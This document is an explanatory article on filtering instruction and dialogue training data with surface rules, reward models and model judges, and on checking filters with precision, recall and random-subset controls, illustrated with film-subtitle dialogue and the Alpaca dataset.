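# Filtering instruction and dialogue data with reward models and rules, and checking the result

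## What data filters do and how their results are checked

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model that only continues text to answer requests. They collect example prompts and responses, then train the model further to give a higher probability to each response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Pairs of requests and responses are called instruction data, and conversations are called dialogue data. Either kind is also domain data if it comes from a single field, such as medicine or banking. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) distinguish request-response pairs from preference data, which contain several responses to one prompt and a record of which response people preferred.

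Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the training data, whether they are right or wrong. The datasets are too big for anyone to read through, and language models wrote a good part of them. A data filter is an automatic procedure that removes some of the examples before training starts. It is easy to mistake evidence that a filter removed the right examples for evidence that the remaining ones train a better model, which is a separate question.

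### What goes wrong in the data

While building a test set for error detection, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023, *DONKII*) found several kinds of error in instruction data. One response in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated for researchers in 2023, computes the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. It correctly adds the numbers to get 34 but then divides by five incorrectly, giving 6.4 instead of 6.8. Another Alpaca prompt asks for a summary of a newspaper article but supplies only the web address, and the response describes the article even though the model could not open it. In an older collection, they found empty outputs and prompts that preprocessing had cut short, sometimes removing the passage the question was about. They also list responses that are related to the task but don't complete it, such as a program for calculating averages when the user wanted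 the average.

Conversations can have faults that single exchanges don't. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) inspected a corpus of banking customer service conversations. They found later turns that drifted from what the customer wanted, long stretches of chitchat at the end, and general advice where the customer had asked for concrete steps. A reply can be accurate and well written but not address the customer's problem, such as a reply about savings accounts to someone whose card is blocked.

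Duplicates and leaked test items are harder to spot because each example can be faultless on its own. "Give three tips for staying healthy" and "Give three tips for keeping healthy" are both fine prompts, but a dataset with forty such variants uses forty examples to teach one lesson. A leaked test item is a question from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that also appears in the training data. Such a leak makes the benchmark score unreliable, though it does not make the model's answers worse. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of the training sets of the open model Olmo 3. The developers have since fixed the error.

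The definition of a defect is less settled than these examples suggest. The three expert annotators in *DONKII* sometimes missed crucial details and changed their labels after discussing the cases. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) defines quality by training utility instead of by defects. Under this definition, a measure tracks quality if the examples it scores highly train a better model than the examples it scores low, on the same budget. An example without defects can still have low training utility. For instance, a correct one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question probably teaches a model very little.

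### Rules that look only at the surface

A heuristic filter is a fixed rule about surface features of the text. Such rules take little compute, so they can run on millions of examples, and people can read them. But surface features only partly match the defects they are used to detect, so the rules remove some good examples and miss some bad ones.

Length is the simplest feature. A minimum removes empty responses and fragments, and a maximum removes runaway output, but the right cut-off depends entirely on the purpose. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, cite one filter for web pages that drops documents of fewer than five words and another that demands at least 50. For the Nemotron models of October 2026, by contrast, NVIDIA removed every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens, in order to keep examples with developed, multi-step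 reasoning. A rule like that also throws away any problem that a good solver finishes quickly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) itself gives some reason for unease here, since its developers saw continued improvement over several passes through data from a teacher model whose reasoning they describe as more concise. (Length can also serve as the whole selection rule, by keeping only the longest responses.)

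Format rules check that an example has the parts it should have. The appendix to *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusual in reporting what share of each dataset each rule removed. Its developers discarded empty outputs and reasoning that opens with a thinking marker but never closes it, which removed 3.22% of one set of 1.2 million examples. These rules are fairly safe, but others work poorly on data they weren't designed for. Albalak and colleagues describe a filter for program code that drops files whose lines are all nearly the same length, and note that it would probably drop poems if applied to ordinary text.

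Repetition rules remove responses in which a reasoning model gets stuck in a loop, a known failure of these models. The Olmo developers searched for sentences or paragraphs that recur ten times or more and phrases that recur fifty times or more, and found mass repetition in about 0.1% of responses from one such model, QwQ. Some of the looping responses end in the correct answer, and the developers chose to discard those too. The filter would presumably also remove songs whose refrains repeat often enough.

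To keep their model reasoning in English, the same developers removed responses in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. This rule removed 3.86% of the OpenAssistant1 conversation dataset, and it would also remove good lessons in Chinese vocabulary. Larger pipelines use a small classifier that estimates the probability that a text is English. One well-known web corpus kept only pages above 0.99, while a later one kept anything above 0.5. Albalak and colleagues warn that these classifiers are biased against dialects such as African-American Vernacular English, and that a strict threshold removes more text in those dialects.

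Lists of banned phrases have two main uses. One is to stop a new model from copying another model's description of itself, which is why the Olmo developers removed examples that mention a model's knowledge cut-off date. The other is to remove obscene or unsafe text, where a common mistake is to also remove legal and medical text that contains the same words. Most single steps in the Olmo pipeline removed at most about one per cent of a dataset. The main exception was a newer portion of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, where a step that uses the dataset's own safety tags removed 48.09%. After all the steps, 36,417 of the 74,997 conversations (49%) remained.

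Deduplication starts with exact copies, which a program finds by computing a short fingerprint of each text and comparing the fingerprints. A common measure for near-copies is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. *Olmo 3* sets the limit at 0.80 for web pages. Deduplication is worthwhile because models memorise a text more readily the more often it recurs, but the usual fast approximations of Jaccard similarity flag long documents as duplicates too often. In instruction data, two word problems that differ only in their numbers will look like near-copies, although their answers differ and a model may well need both.

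To remove test items, filters similarly compare the training data with the benchmark. A typical rule deletes any training example that shares a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens (a 13-gram) with a test question. Skipping this check can distort benchmark scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with the training pool because both came from the same source, which the original script had wrongly treated as evaluation-only. Removing those questions from the test changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

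The rule can wrongly flag harmless texts that contain stock phrases, so the Olmo developers give rare sequences more weight than common ones. Its larger failing is that it misses reworded duplicates of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard removal methods on training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. On programming-contest problems, the best single method removed 6.5% of these duplicates, and all methods together removed 10.87%. On a set of simple Python tasks, all methods together removed 0.57%.

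### Reward models and model judges

Rules of this kind will not find content errors such as the 6.4 in Alpaca. To find those, developers use scorers trained on language, mainly reward models and model judges.

A reward model gives a prompt x and a response y a single number, r(x,y). Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a number instead of a next word, and train it on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

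P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that people prefer a is 0.5. If a scores two points higher than b, it is about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. When a leads by two points, that penalty is about 0.13 if people chose a and about 2.13 if they chose b, so after a confident mistake, training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

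Reward model training uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes nothing in training, which is why it is an open question whether scores for different prompts can be compared. No particular score means "correct" either. The model learns what annotators preferred, and annotators disagree so much that, according to Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on older preference test sets reaches at most 60 to 70%. Their own benchmark uses pairs in which one response is verifiably better. The best open reward model they tested scored 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on the section with trick questions and subtle differences, where guessing gives 50. They also cite a finding that rewards correlate strongly with output length, and a filter built on a model with this length bias will also filter by length.

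A model judge doesn't need to be trained on preference data. It is a general language model prompted to rate an example, say from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two responses. It is quick to set up and can draw on what a large model has learned, though *RightDiff* (2026) notes that these judges are prone to stylistic shortcuts. Judges that compare two responses can also change their verdict when the responses swap places, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran every comparison in both orders. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) points out that order can't affect a reward model that scores each response separately. With enough preference data from the field in question, a reward model can also be more accurate than a judge and cheaper to run. Without such data, the judge may be the only practical choice. Generative reward models combine features of both, because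 they are trained for judging but write out an assessment before giving a preference.

### From scores to a dataset

Once examples have scores, the developer must decide which to keep. Threshold filtering keeps every example whose score exceeds a fixed value, so the size of the filtered set depends on how many examples pass. *DKL* (2026) has a Llama model rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and keeps only those rated 10. This left 313 of 425 pairs in one set and 1,554 of 2,269 in another.

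In top-fraction selection, the developer instead fixes the number or share of examples to keep and accepts whatever quality standard results. A rule that keeps the top 80% will keep some bad examples if half the pool is bad, and will discard good ones if the pool is nearly clean. The highest-scoring examples also tend to be of one kind. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep 10,000 examples from pools of 52,000 to 100,000, so they first sort the prompts into a thousand clusters by topic and take the best-scoring examples from each to avoid this.

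In best-of-n selection, a model generates n responses to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one enters the dataset. Every prompt stays in the dataset, and the scorer only has to compare responses to the same prompt, which is what training with the Bradley-Terry formula teaches it to do. The model's ability limits the method. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight attempts is right with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, but the scorer still has to pick a right one. If the model never solves the problem, best-of-n selection adds a wrong answer with a relatively high score. Benchmarks give some guidance on which scorer to use. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results in best-of-n selection on other tasks.

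### Four ways to check a filter

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 2,000 are defective, and a filter removes 2,500.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,750 | 750 | 2,500 |
| Kept | 250 | 7,250 | 7,500 |

The filter's precision, the share of removed examples that were defective, is 70% (1,750 of 2,500). Its recall, the share of defective examples that it removed, is 87.5% (1,750 of 2,000). Filtering lowers the defect rate from 20% to 3.3% (250 of 7,500), but it also removes 750 good examples, a little over 9% of all the good ones. Removing 2,500 examples at random would have had a precision of about 20% and left the defect rate roughly unchanged.

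In practice nobody has this table, and the easiest substitute is to have people read a sample. If they read only what the filter kept, they can estimate the 3.3% defect rate among kept examples and nothing else. Even that estimate is rough, because a sample of 200 kept examples should contain about seven defective ones but could easily contain three or eleven by chance. In *DSEBench* (2025), a language model labelled pairs of datasets and search queries, and rules then removed implausible labels. A manual check of 3,378 cases put accuracy above 85%, up from 73% for one kind of label and 69% for the other. The paper acknowledges that the rules may also have removed good labels, and reading the remaining labels cannot show how many.

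Measuring a filter's precision and recall requires labels for both removed and kept examples. *RARE* (2026) reports both measures for two model-based filters used to remove poor material while building a search benchmark. Reviewers checked 240 items for each filter. Precision was 57.5% and 50.8%, and recall was 89.6% and 83.6%, so close to half of what the filters removed was fine. The developers accepted this because they considered a flawed test question more harmful than the loss of a good one. The trade-off could differ for training data.

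The recall figures need some care, though, because the reviewers saw equal numbers of items that had passed and failed. That split is sensible for reviewing, but it doesn't match a filter that passes most items. Of 120 items that had passed the first filter, 8 were bad. If that filter removed a quarter of all items and the error rates were the same, its recall over the whole collection would be about 74%.

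Average precision, a related measure, summarises a whole ranking instead of one cut-off. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used it to test error detectors that use the probability a model assigns to each response during training. On planted errors, the best detector reached 84.3%, compared with 50% for a random ranking. On real errors in Alpaca, it reached 55.4%, compared with 45.1% for a random ranking. A filter that does well on planted errors may therefore do little better than chance on real ones.

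These measures describe the dataset and count every defect equally. They don't show whether the 250 defects that remain are trivial slips or persuasive falsehoods, or whether the 750 lost examples include nearly everything on one medical topic. Most importantly, they don't measure what a model learns from the data. Finding that out requires training models, and the choice of comparison set then matters.

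The tempting comparison is between a model trained on the filtered data and one trained on everything. In the worked example those two sets differ in defect rate, 3.3% against 20%, but also in size, 7,500 against 10,000. With the same number of passes through the data, the larger set also means more updates to the model. A random-subset control removes the difference in size: it trains on 7,500 examples drawn at random, about 1,500 of them defective. The gain over the full dataset then splits into two parts:

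filtered − full = (filtered − random) + (random − full).

The first part is the effect of choosing these examples over others, and the second is the effect of having fewer.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had already been through instruction training, on Alpaca prompts with responses from GPT-4. Training on all 52,000 examples gave an average benchmark score of 64.02. Training on 10,000 examples chosen by an existing selection method, SelectIT, gave 65.52, while 10,000 random examples gave 66.76. The 1.50-point gain over the full set therefore came from using fewer examples, which raised the score by 2.74 points, while SelectIT's choices lowered it by 1.24. Comparing only with the full set can also hide a benefit from selection. On a Llama model with the same data, a method called Rethinking scored 47.06, against 47.15 for the full set and 46.06 for random examples.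 Selection raised the score by one point, which offset most of the loss from using less data.

Comparing a filtered set with a random subset of the same number of examples doesn't control for the amount of text, so a filter biased toward long responses gives its model more tokens to train on. Necula and colleagues therefore sorted examples by each measure, split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a model on each bin. The ratio of response length to prompt length predicted training utility best. Similarity in meaning between response and prompt looked good on one dataset, but on the other the middle bin beat the top one. They used a single random seed, and they warn against using any one measure as a universal filter.

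It also helps to include the untuned model in the comparison. Li and colleagues, the banking researchers, ranked ten alternatives on twelve measures in their experiments with general assistant dialogues. For a Llama model, the untuned version had an average rank of 5.00 (lower is better), ahead of training on all the data (5.67), on random dialogues (6.92) and on dialogues chosen by simple statistics such as short answers and self-repetition (7.00). For a Qwen model, the statistical filter (5.67) and random selection (5.58) were again almost level, and both ranked ahead of training on all the data (7.25). Without the random control, the filter would have looked like an improvement over using all the data.

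Tests of the trained model are the only direct evidence that filtering helped, but they are only as reliable as the benchmark or judge they use. If a judge that favors longer answers picks the data and a similar judge grades the model, the score may rise simply because the answers got longer. Leaked test items also inflate scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded test items into training data at a realistic rate of four in 10,000, scores on other questions from the same benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points. If a filter happened to keep more of those items than random selection did, it would appear to have improved the data.

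A result that shows no improvement is also ambiguous. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work in which low or moderate noise left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. A filter with the precision and recall of the worked example could therefore cut the defect rate to a sixth, and a model trained on the filtered data could still score no better than the random control, either because the defects were doing little harm or because the benchmark doesn't measure what they damaged.

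## Film subtitles: rules and relatedness scores for dialogue data

Before developers had large sets of written instructions, they trained chatbots on conversations from sources such as film scripts, tweets and forum threads. The model received one line of dialogue and learned to produce the next. A popular source was OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles with hundreds of millions of English lines on many subjects. Its main flaw was that the second line of a training pair was often not a reply to the first.

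### Why the next line may not be a reply

Subtitle files contain the text and its timing, but usually not who is speaking. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) describes an early neural chatbot whose developers assumed that consecutive sentences came from different characters. When this assumption is wrong, the model learns to continue the user's speech instead of answering it. In an example from Lison and Bibauw's *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal* (2017), a general introduces himself and asks whether the listener recognises his voice, and a model trained on raw subtitles picks a response in which another general introduces himself.

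Two neighbouring lines can also come from different scenes or, according to *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019), even different shows. Other lines refer to people or objects on screen, which a model trained on text has no access to.

One remedy is to work out who is speaking. Lison and Bibauw matched subtitles to scripts that name the speakers, then kept pairs from two-person exchanges in which the speaker changed and the reply could be understood without knowing the characters. They used the 95,624 pairs that qualified, only about 0.1% of the corpus, to train a second model that gave each remaining pair a weight, so that doubtful pairs counted for less in training the chatbot. With weights, the chatbot ranked the true reply first among ten candidates 47% of the time on one test set, up from 44%. But people rated its responses 3.04 out of 5, against 2.97 without weights, a difference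 that was not statistically significant. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) describes a simpler method, in which a classifier predicts whether two lines have the same speaker and a new dialogue starts after any gap of more than five seconds.

### From 441 million lines to 80 million pairs

Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough attempt to filter the pairs themselves, in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*. They first asked native speakers to rate how acceptable 100 random pairs were as dialogue, on a scale from 1 to 5. About a quarter of the ratings were 1 or 2, and only about half were 4 or 5. The raters agreed only weakly (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how well any automatic score can match them.

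The English corpus had about 441 million lines. A length rule kept a pair of consecutive lines only if each line had between 3 and 25 words, which left 230.6 million pairs. Three more rules removed pairs that a language detector did not classify as English, pairs whose reply merely repeated the first line, and duplicate pairs. The rule against duplicates targeted material such as the opening scene of a serial, which recurs in every episode. This first pass left 79.6 million pairs, about 35% of those that met the length rule.

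None of these rules tests whether the second line answers the first. The length rule also removes one-word answers such as "Yes", many of which are good replies.

### Connectivity and relatedness

Akama and colleagues therefore scored each remaining pair of lines in two ways, without human labels. The first, connectivity, measures whether the two lines contain phrases that typically go together in a question and its answer, such as "why" and "because". To find these phrases, they used machine translation software that learns which phrases in one language correspond to which in another, and treated the reply as a translation of the first line. They dropped phrase pairs that occurred together fewer than 200 times and pairs of identical phrases, which left 68,891 phrase pairs.

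For a first line x and a reply y, the connectivity score is a sum over all the listed phrase pairs (f, e) with f in x and e in y:

S_C(x,y) = Σ max(nPMI(f,e), 0) · (|f|/|x|) · (|e|/|y|).

Here nPMI is normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two phrases occur together than they would by chance. It is 0 at the chance level and at most 1. The bars denote word counts, so a phrase pair adds more to the score when its phrases make up a larger share of their lines. Suppose a two-word phrase in a four-word question is paired with a one-word phrase in a five-word reply, and their nPMI is 0.2. That pair adds 0.2 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 0.02 to the score.

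Content relatedness measures whether the lines share a topic. Each line gets a vector, a list of numbers computed from the vectors of its words, with common words counting for less. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero:

S_R(x,y) = max(cos(v(x), v(y)), 0).

The final score is a weighted sum:

S(x,y) = α·S_C(x,y) + β·S_R(x,y), where α = 1/(mean of S_C) and β = 1/(mean of S_R).

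Dividing each score by its average over the corpus puts both on the same scale, so a pair that is average on both gets 1 + 1 = 2. When one character asks "what do you want me to do?" and the other says to kick someone off the team, the pair scores 10.20 for connectivity and 1.53 for relatedness. A remark about putting a nail in someone's head, followed by "Who are they", scores 0.74 for connectivity and 0 for relatedness.

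### Agreement with human ratings

On 200 pairs rated by five people each, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.375 with the average rating, compared with 0.301 for relatedness alone and 0.204 for connectivity alone. This correlation is modest and leaves plenty of room for mistakes. For example, people gave "What happened to your hand?" followed by "Just a scratch" 4.8 out of 5, but the formula gave it only 1.38 because the two lines share no topic words that it could match.

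Of the 200 pairs, 77 had an average rating of at least 4, and 27 of those were in the lower-scoring half. So if the filter removes half the data, over a quarter of what it removes is clearly acceptable dialogue. Even if every pair rated below 4 counts as defective, the filter's precision is 73%, compared with 61.5% for removing pairs at random. Akama and colleagues accepted the loss because the corpus was large.

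### Response models trained on the filtered pairs

For the second check, they trained the same kind of model on all the pairs and on several filtered sets of 40 million, for at most 100,000 steps each. People then rated responses to 100 test lines. A response counts as acceptable in the table if its average rating was 3 or more. The translation filter is a method for cleaning translation data with a neural model, and the two entropy filters come from earlier work on generic replies.

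| Training data | Correlation of score with human ratings of pairs | Acceptable responses | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 79.4 million pairs | – | 62% | 8.4 |
| Connectivity and relatedness | 0.375 | 85% | 7.1 |
| Connectivity only | 0.204 | 81% | 7.3 |
| Relatedness only | 0.301 | 80% | 7.9 |
| Translation filter | 0.297 | 68% | 8.6 |
| Entropy of the first line | −0.117 | 75% | 8.0 |
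| Entropy of the reply | 0.046 | 35% | 18.3 |

A gap of 23 points on 100 responses is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point lead over the first entropy filter is less certain. The filters' correlations with human ratings of the pairs would have predicted these results poorly. The translation filter's scores correlated with the ratings about as strongly as the relatedness scores did, but the model trained on its filtered data did much worse. That model also did worse than one trained with a filter whose scores had no clear relation to the ratings.

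The comparison did not include a model trained on a random subset of the same size, so part of the 23-point gain could come from training on fewer pairs. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the other filters kept just as many pairs and their models ranged from 35% to 75%. A smaller experiment on Japanese subtitles also suggests this, because acceptable responses rose from 61% to 73% when the filter removed only about 10% of 1.9 million pairs.

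The automatic measures were more mixed. The filtered model used 345 different words in its English test responses, compared with 127 for the unfiltered model and 1,301 in the human replies. On BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the original reply, the filtered model scored 9.4 and the unfiltered model 8.8. Those scores leave out BLEU's usual penalty for short output. With the penalty, the filtered model scored lower, at 7.1 against 8.4.

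The greater variety in the replies of the model trained on filtered data is surprising, because the replies that the filter kept were no more varied than those it removed. A plausible explanation is that training on unrelated pairs makes a model's replies duller. If nothing in the first line helps to predict the reply, the model's safest guess is a common reply. For example, given the line "Because we want to keep him safe", the model trained on unfiltered data responded that it didn't know what the speaker was talking about, while the one trained on filtered data responded "We need to get him out of here."

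### Removing generic replies

A year earlier, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, had attacked dullness directly. Their target was the reply that fits almost anywhere, such as "I don't know". For each reply t, they looked at all the lines s that came before it in the data and computed the entropy:

H(t) = −Σ p(s|t) · log2 p(s|t), where p(s|t) is the share of t's occurrences that follow s.

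A reply has an entropy of 0 if it always follows the same line, and 3 if it follows eight different lines equally often. Applying the same formula to the replies each first line receives identifies first lines with many different replies, such as "What did you do today?"

The two filters can therefore give opposite results for the same pair. The entropy filter removes "I don't know" as a reply to a question about where someone went, even though it is a fine answer. It keeps an unusual sentence from the next scene, which doesn't answer the question, because that sentence occurs only once and so has an entropy of 0.

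Their main dataset was DailyDialog, which contains 13,000 everyday conversations, and they removed utterances with an entropy above 1. This threshold is low, because an utterance that appears three times, after three different lines, already has an entropy of 1.58. Filtering by reply removed 6.98% of the pairs, and filtering by either side removed 12.2%. The first lines with the highest entropy included "yes", "thank you", "why?" and "what do you mean?" These are dull only if a chatbot overuses them. A model trained on few examples of them has fewer chances to learn when to agree, ask for clarification or admit ignorance, and the filter removes them whether or not they suited the conversation.

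On DailyDialog, the model trained without high-entropy replies beat the model trained on unfiltered data on 16 of 17 automatic measures. But Csaky and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and they had doubts about the measures because most kept improving long after the model began memorising its training data. Gains on film dialogue and tweets were smaller. On tweets, the model's average response grew from 20.6 to 29.0 words with filtering, while human replies averaged 14.0.

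The same thing happened when Akama and colleagues applied the reply filter to OpenSubtitles. Responses doubled in length and only 35% were acceptable. Asked "Which is where exactly?", the model responded "I don't know what you're talking about, but I don't know where you are", a longer version of the kind of reply the filter was supposed to discourage. This test was harsher than the original because it removed half the data. But a version that removed only about a tenth also produced long responses, averaging 16.7 words. On the Japanese data, where people did rate a version with a tenth removed, the reply filter's model scored 66% against 61% for the unfiltered one. The damage seems to depend on the corpus as well as on the share removed.

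*Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) tested the two-sided entropy filter with four kinds of model on both OpenSubtitles and DailyDialog. In seven of the eight comparisons, the responses became less varied by the simplest measure, the share of distinct words. All eight models also became worse at predicting the real replies in the test set, which is partly expected because real people do say "I don't know". Filtering OpenSubtitles by one attribute at a time improved both prediction and word overlap for six of the seven attributes tested, including relatedness and fluency. Removing unspecific replies improved neither. The paper's own filter combined all seven attributes. In a human comparison on OpenSubtitles, people preferred responses from a Transformer model trained on the filtered data 52% of the time, and those from the same model trained on all the data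 8% of the time.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Filtering*, argued against filtering because a pair that scores badly on one attribute may be good on another, and because the gains depend heavily on how much of the data a filter removes. They instead trained a model on all the data, then trained small add-on modules on the best pairs for each attribute. On DailyDialog, this roughly doubled the variety of responses compared with a model trained only on pairs selected by Akama's score.

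### What later pipelines kept

Reddit data avoids part of the subtitle problem because the site records which comment answers which, but developers still filtered it with surface rules. For *DialoGPT* (2019), a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues, the developers removed web links, repeated words, markup, offensive phrases and overlong exchanges. They also removed bland responses, defined as those made up largely of three-word sequences that occur more than 1,000 times, but these were only about 1% of the data. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes similar rules for 1.5 billion comments, along with a rule that removes all the replies below a removed comment.

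*ChatPLUG* (2023) still filters for relatedness, but in a different form. Its pipeline first applies rules to remove advertisements, unsafe content and certain generic responses. A model trained on hand-labelled conversations then scores the remaining data for relevance, and the developers set a separate threshold for each data source. Filters for general instruction data also combine rules with model scores, often from reward models.

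The clearest descendant is the 2026 method of Li and colleagues, who inspected the banking conversations. A language model lists the people, products and other entities in each answer. The answer scores higher if the user has already mentioned them, which is a kind of topic relatedness, and if they have not appeared in earlier answers, which discourages repetition. The model separately rates whether the form of the answer suits the question, for example steps for a troubleshooting request, much as connectivity matched "why" with "because". The method also groups dialogues by topic and avoids near-duplicates, so its results don't isolate the effect of relatedness. This time, however, the comparison included a random control, which the method easily beat, with an average rank of 1.25 among the ten alternatives for both models. On one of the three benchmarks, though, model judges rated the untuned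 models at least as highly as the tuned ones.

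## Alpaca: hand cleaning, model ratings and repair

By 2023, language models could write instruction data themselves. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to build a training set for less than $500. The team showed the model samples from 175 prompts and responses that people had written, and had it produce more in the same style. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model trained only to continue text, on the resulting 52,002 examples. Five students on the team compared the new model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred the new model's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

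Because the dataset was cheap, public and visibly flawed, other researchers used it to test many ways of cleaning instruction data and to study how fine-tuning affects a model's safety.

### Errors in the data and the volunteer clean-up

Because text-davinci-003 generated the prompts as well as the responses, many prompts refer to things that aren't there. In one, the task is to write a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input is just the words "The article". According to the response, rescuers freed 63 bears. Other prompts refer to a missing photo or table. Some responses are empty, and others contain simple mistakes, such as giving the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 8 when the prompt listed 2, 4 and 2008.

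In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 language experts at Huawei review 6,000 random Alpaca examples. The experts set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision, most often because the prompt lacked something essential. They revised 2,301 of the rest, or 46.8%. Only 6.7% of the revised responses mainly needed a fact or calculation corrected. Two thirds mainly needed more explanation, more background, a clearer layout or a warmer tone, so someone checking only for errors would have left most of those alone.

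Volunteers began cleaning the Alpaca data, correcting examples partly by hand and partly with text rules. Their project, AlpacaDataCleaned, dates from 21 March 2023, eight days after the Stanford announcement, according to the open-source software index ecosyste.ms. Weber-Genzel and colleagues later took 300 original examples that no longer appeared in the cleaned version and compared each with its closest match there. All three annotators picked the same example as clearly better in only about half of the pairs.

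The clean-up seems to have made little difference to the trained model. When the Huawei team compared several versions of Alpaca 7B on four test sets, the original had an average win rate of 50.8% against a fixed set of reference answers, and the version trained on the cleaned data had 51.1%. (The judge was PandaLM, a small open model, and a tie counts as half a win.)

A small experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues on another dataset suggests why. About 8% of their training examples were wrong, and correcting them raised the trained model's score only from 35.7 to 35.9. Errors that always come with the same prompt wording may have a larger effect. In the training data of an older model, T0, the same researchers found a prompt template whose responses were all empty, and T0 always gave an empty response to that template.

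### AlpaGasus: keeping what ChatGPT rates highly

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead of human readers to judge the examples. They showed it each prompt and response, asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept every example rated 4.5 or higher. This left 9,229 examples, about 18% of the original set.

The published ratings suggest that ChatGPT considered more than accuracy. A comparison of commercial and investment banks got 4.0, below the threshold, because it "could benefit from more detail". A list of drinks that names milkshakes twice got 4.5. ChatGPT also gave 2.0 to a response that called a banana a vegetable, but its stated reason was that the response had called the banana an animal.

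The experts in the Huawei review set aside or revised about 56% of their sample, whereas the filter removed 82% of the whole dataset. As a rough estimate, then, at least three in ten of the examples the filter removed were sound ones that the experts would have left unchanged.

Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data and on all the data, using Alpaca's own training script and the same number of passes through each set. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes on the filtered data instead of 80. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, with each pair shown in both orders. The model trained on the filtered data won on all four, at both 7B and 13B parameters. It also beat a model trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples, a comparison that the subtitle study by Akama and colleagues lacked.

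A looser threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples. The resulting model beat the full-data model on two test sets, showed no advantage on the other two, and did worse than the model trained on 9,229 examples. ChatGPT rated in half-point steps, so the two filtered sets differ by the roughly 30,000 examples it rated exactly 4.0. Removing the 13,000 lowest-rated examples, which presumably include most of the outright errors, helped only a little. Most of the gain came from also removing responses that ChatGPT considered largely accurate but not quite good enough. Part of this could be an effect of dataset size, since there was no random control with 39,000 examples. But models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 examples did worse than the one trained on all of them, so a smaller dataset wasn't an advantage in itself.

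The approach also worked on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, of which 2,996 passed the filter. With GPT-4's responses to the Alpaca prompts, training on a filtered quarter of the data clearly beat training on a random quarter but only roughly matched training on the full set.

### The benchmark results

Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. The four benchmarks in the table test difficult reasoning (BBH), reading comprehension (DROP), programming (HumanEval) and exam knowledge in many subjects (MMLU).

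| Model size and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9k | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, filtered 9k | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, all 52k | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, random 9k | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, filtered 9k | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, all 52k | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

The filtered data beat the random subset in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that the ratings carry some information. But many of the margins are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 7B filtered model's half-point lead over the full-data model is less than one problem.

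On MMLU the full dataset won at both sizes, by 40.86 to 38.78 and by 47.89 to 46.12. Splitting the 7B difference into the effect of choosing and the effect of having fewer examples gives:

38.78 − 40.86 = (38.78 − 36.93) + (36.93 − 40.86), or −2.08 = 1.85 − 3.93.

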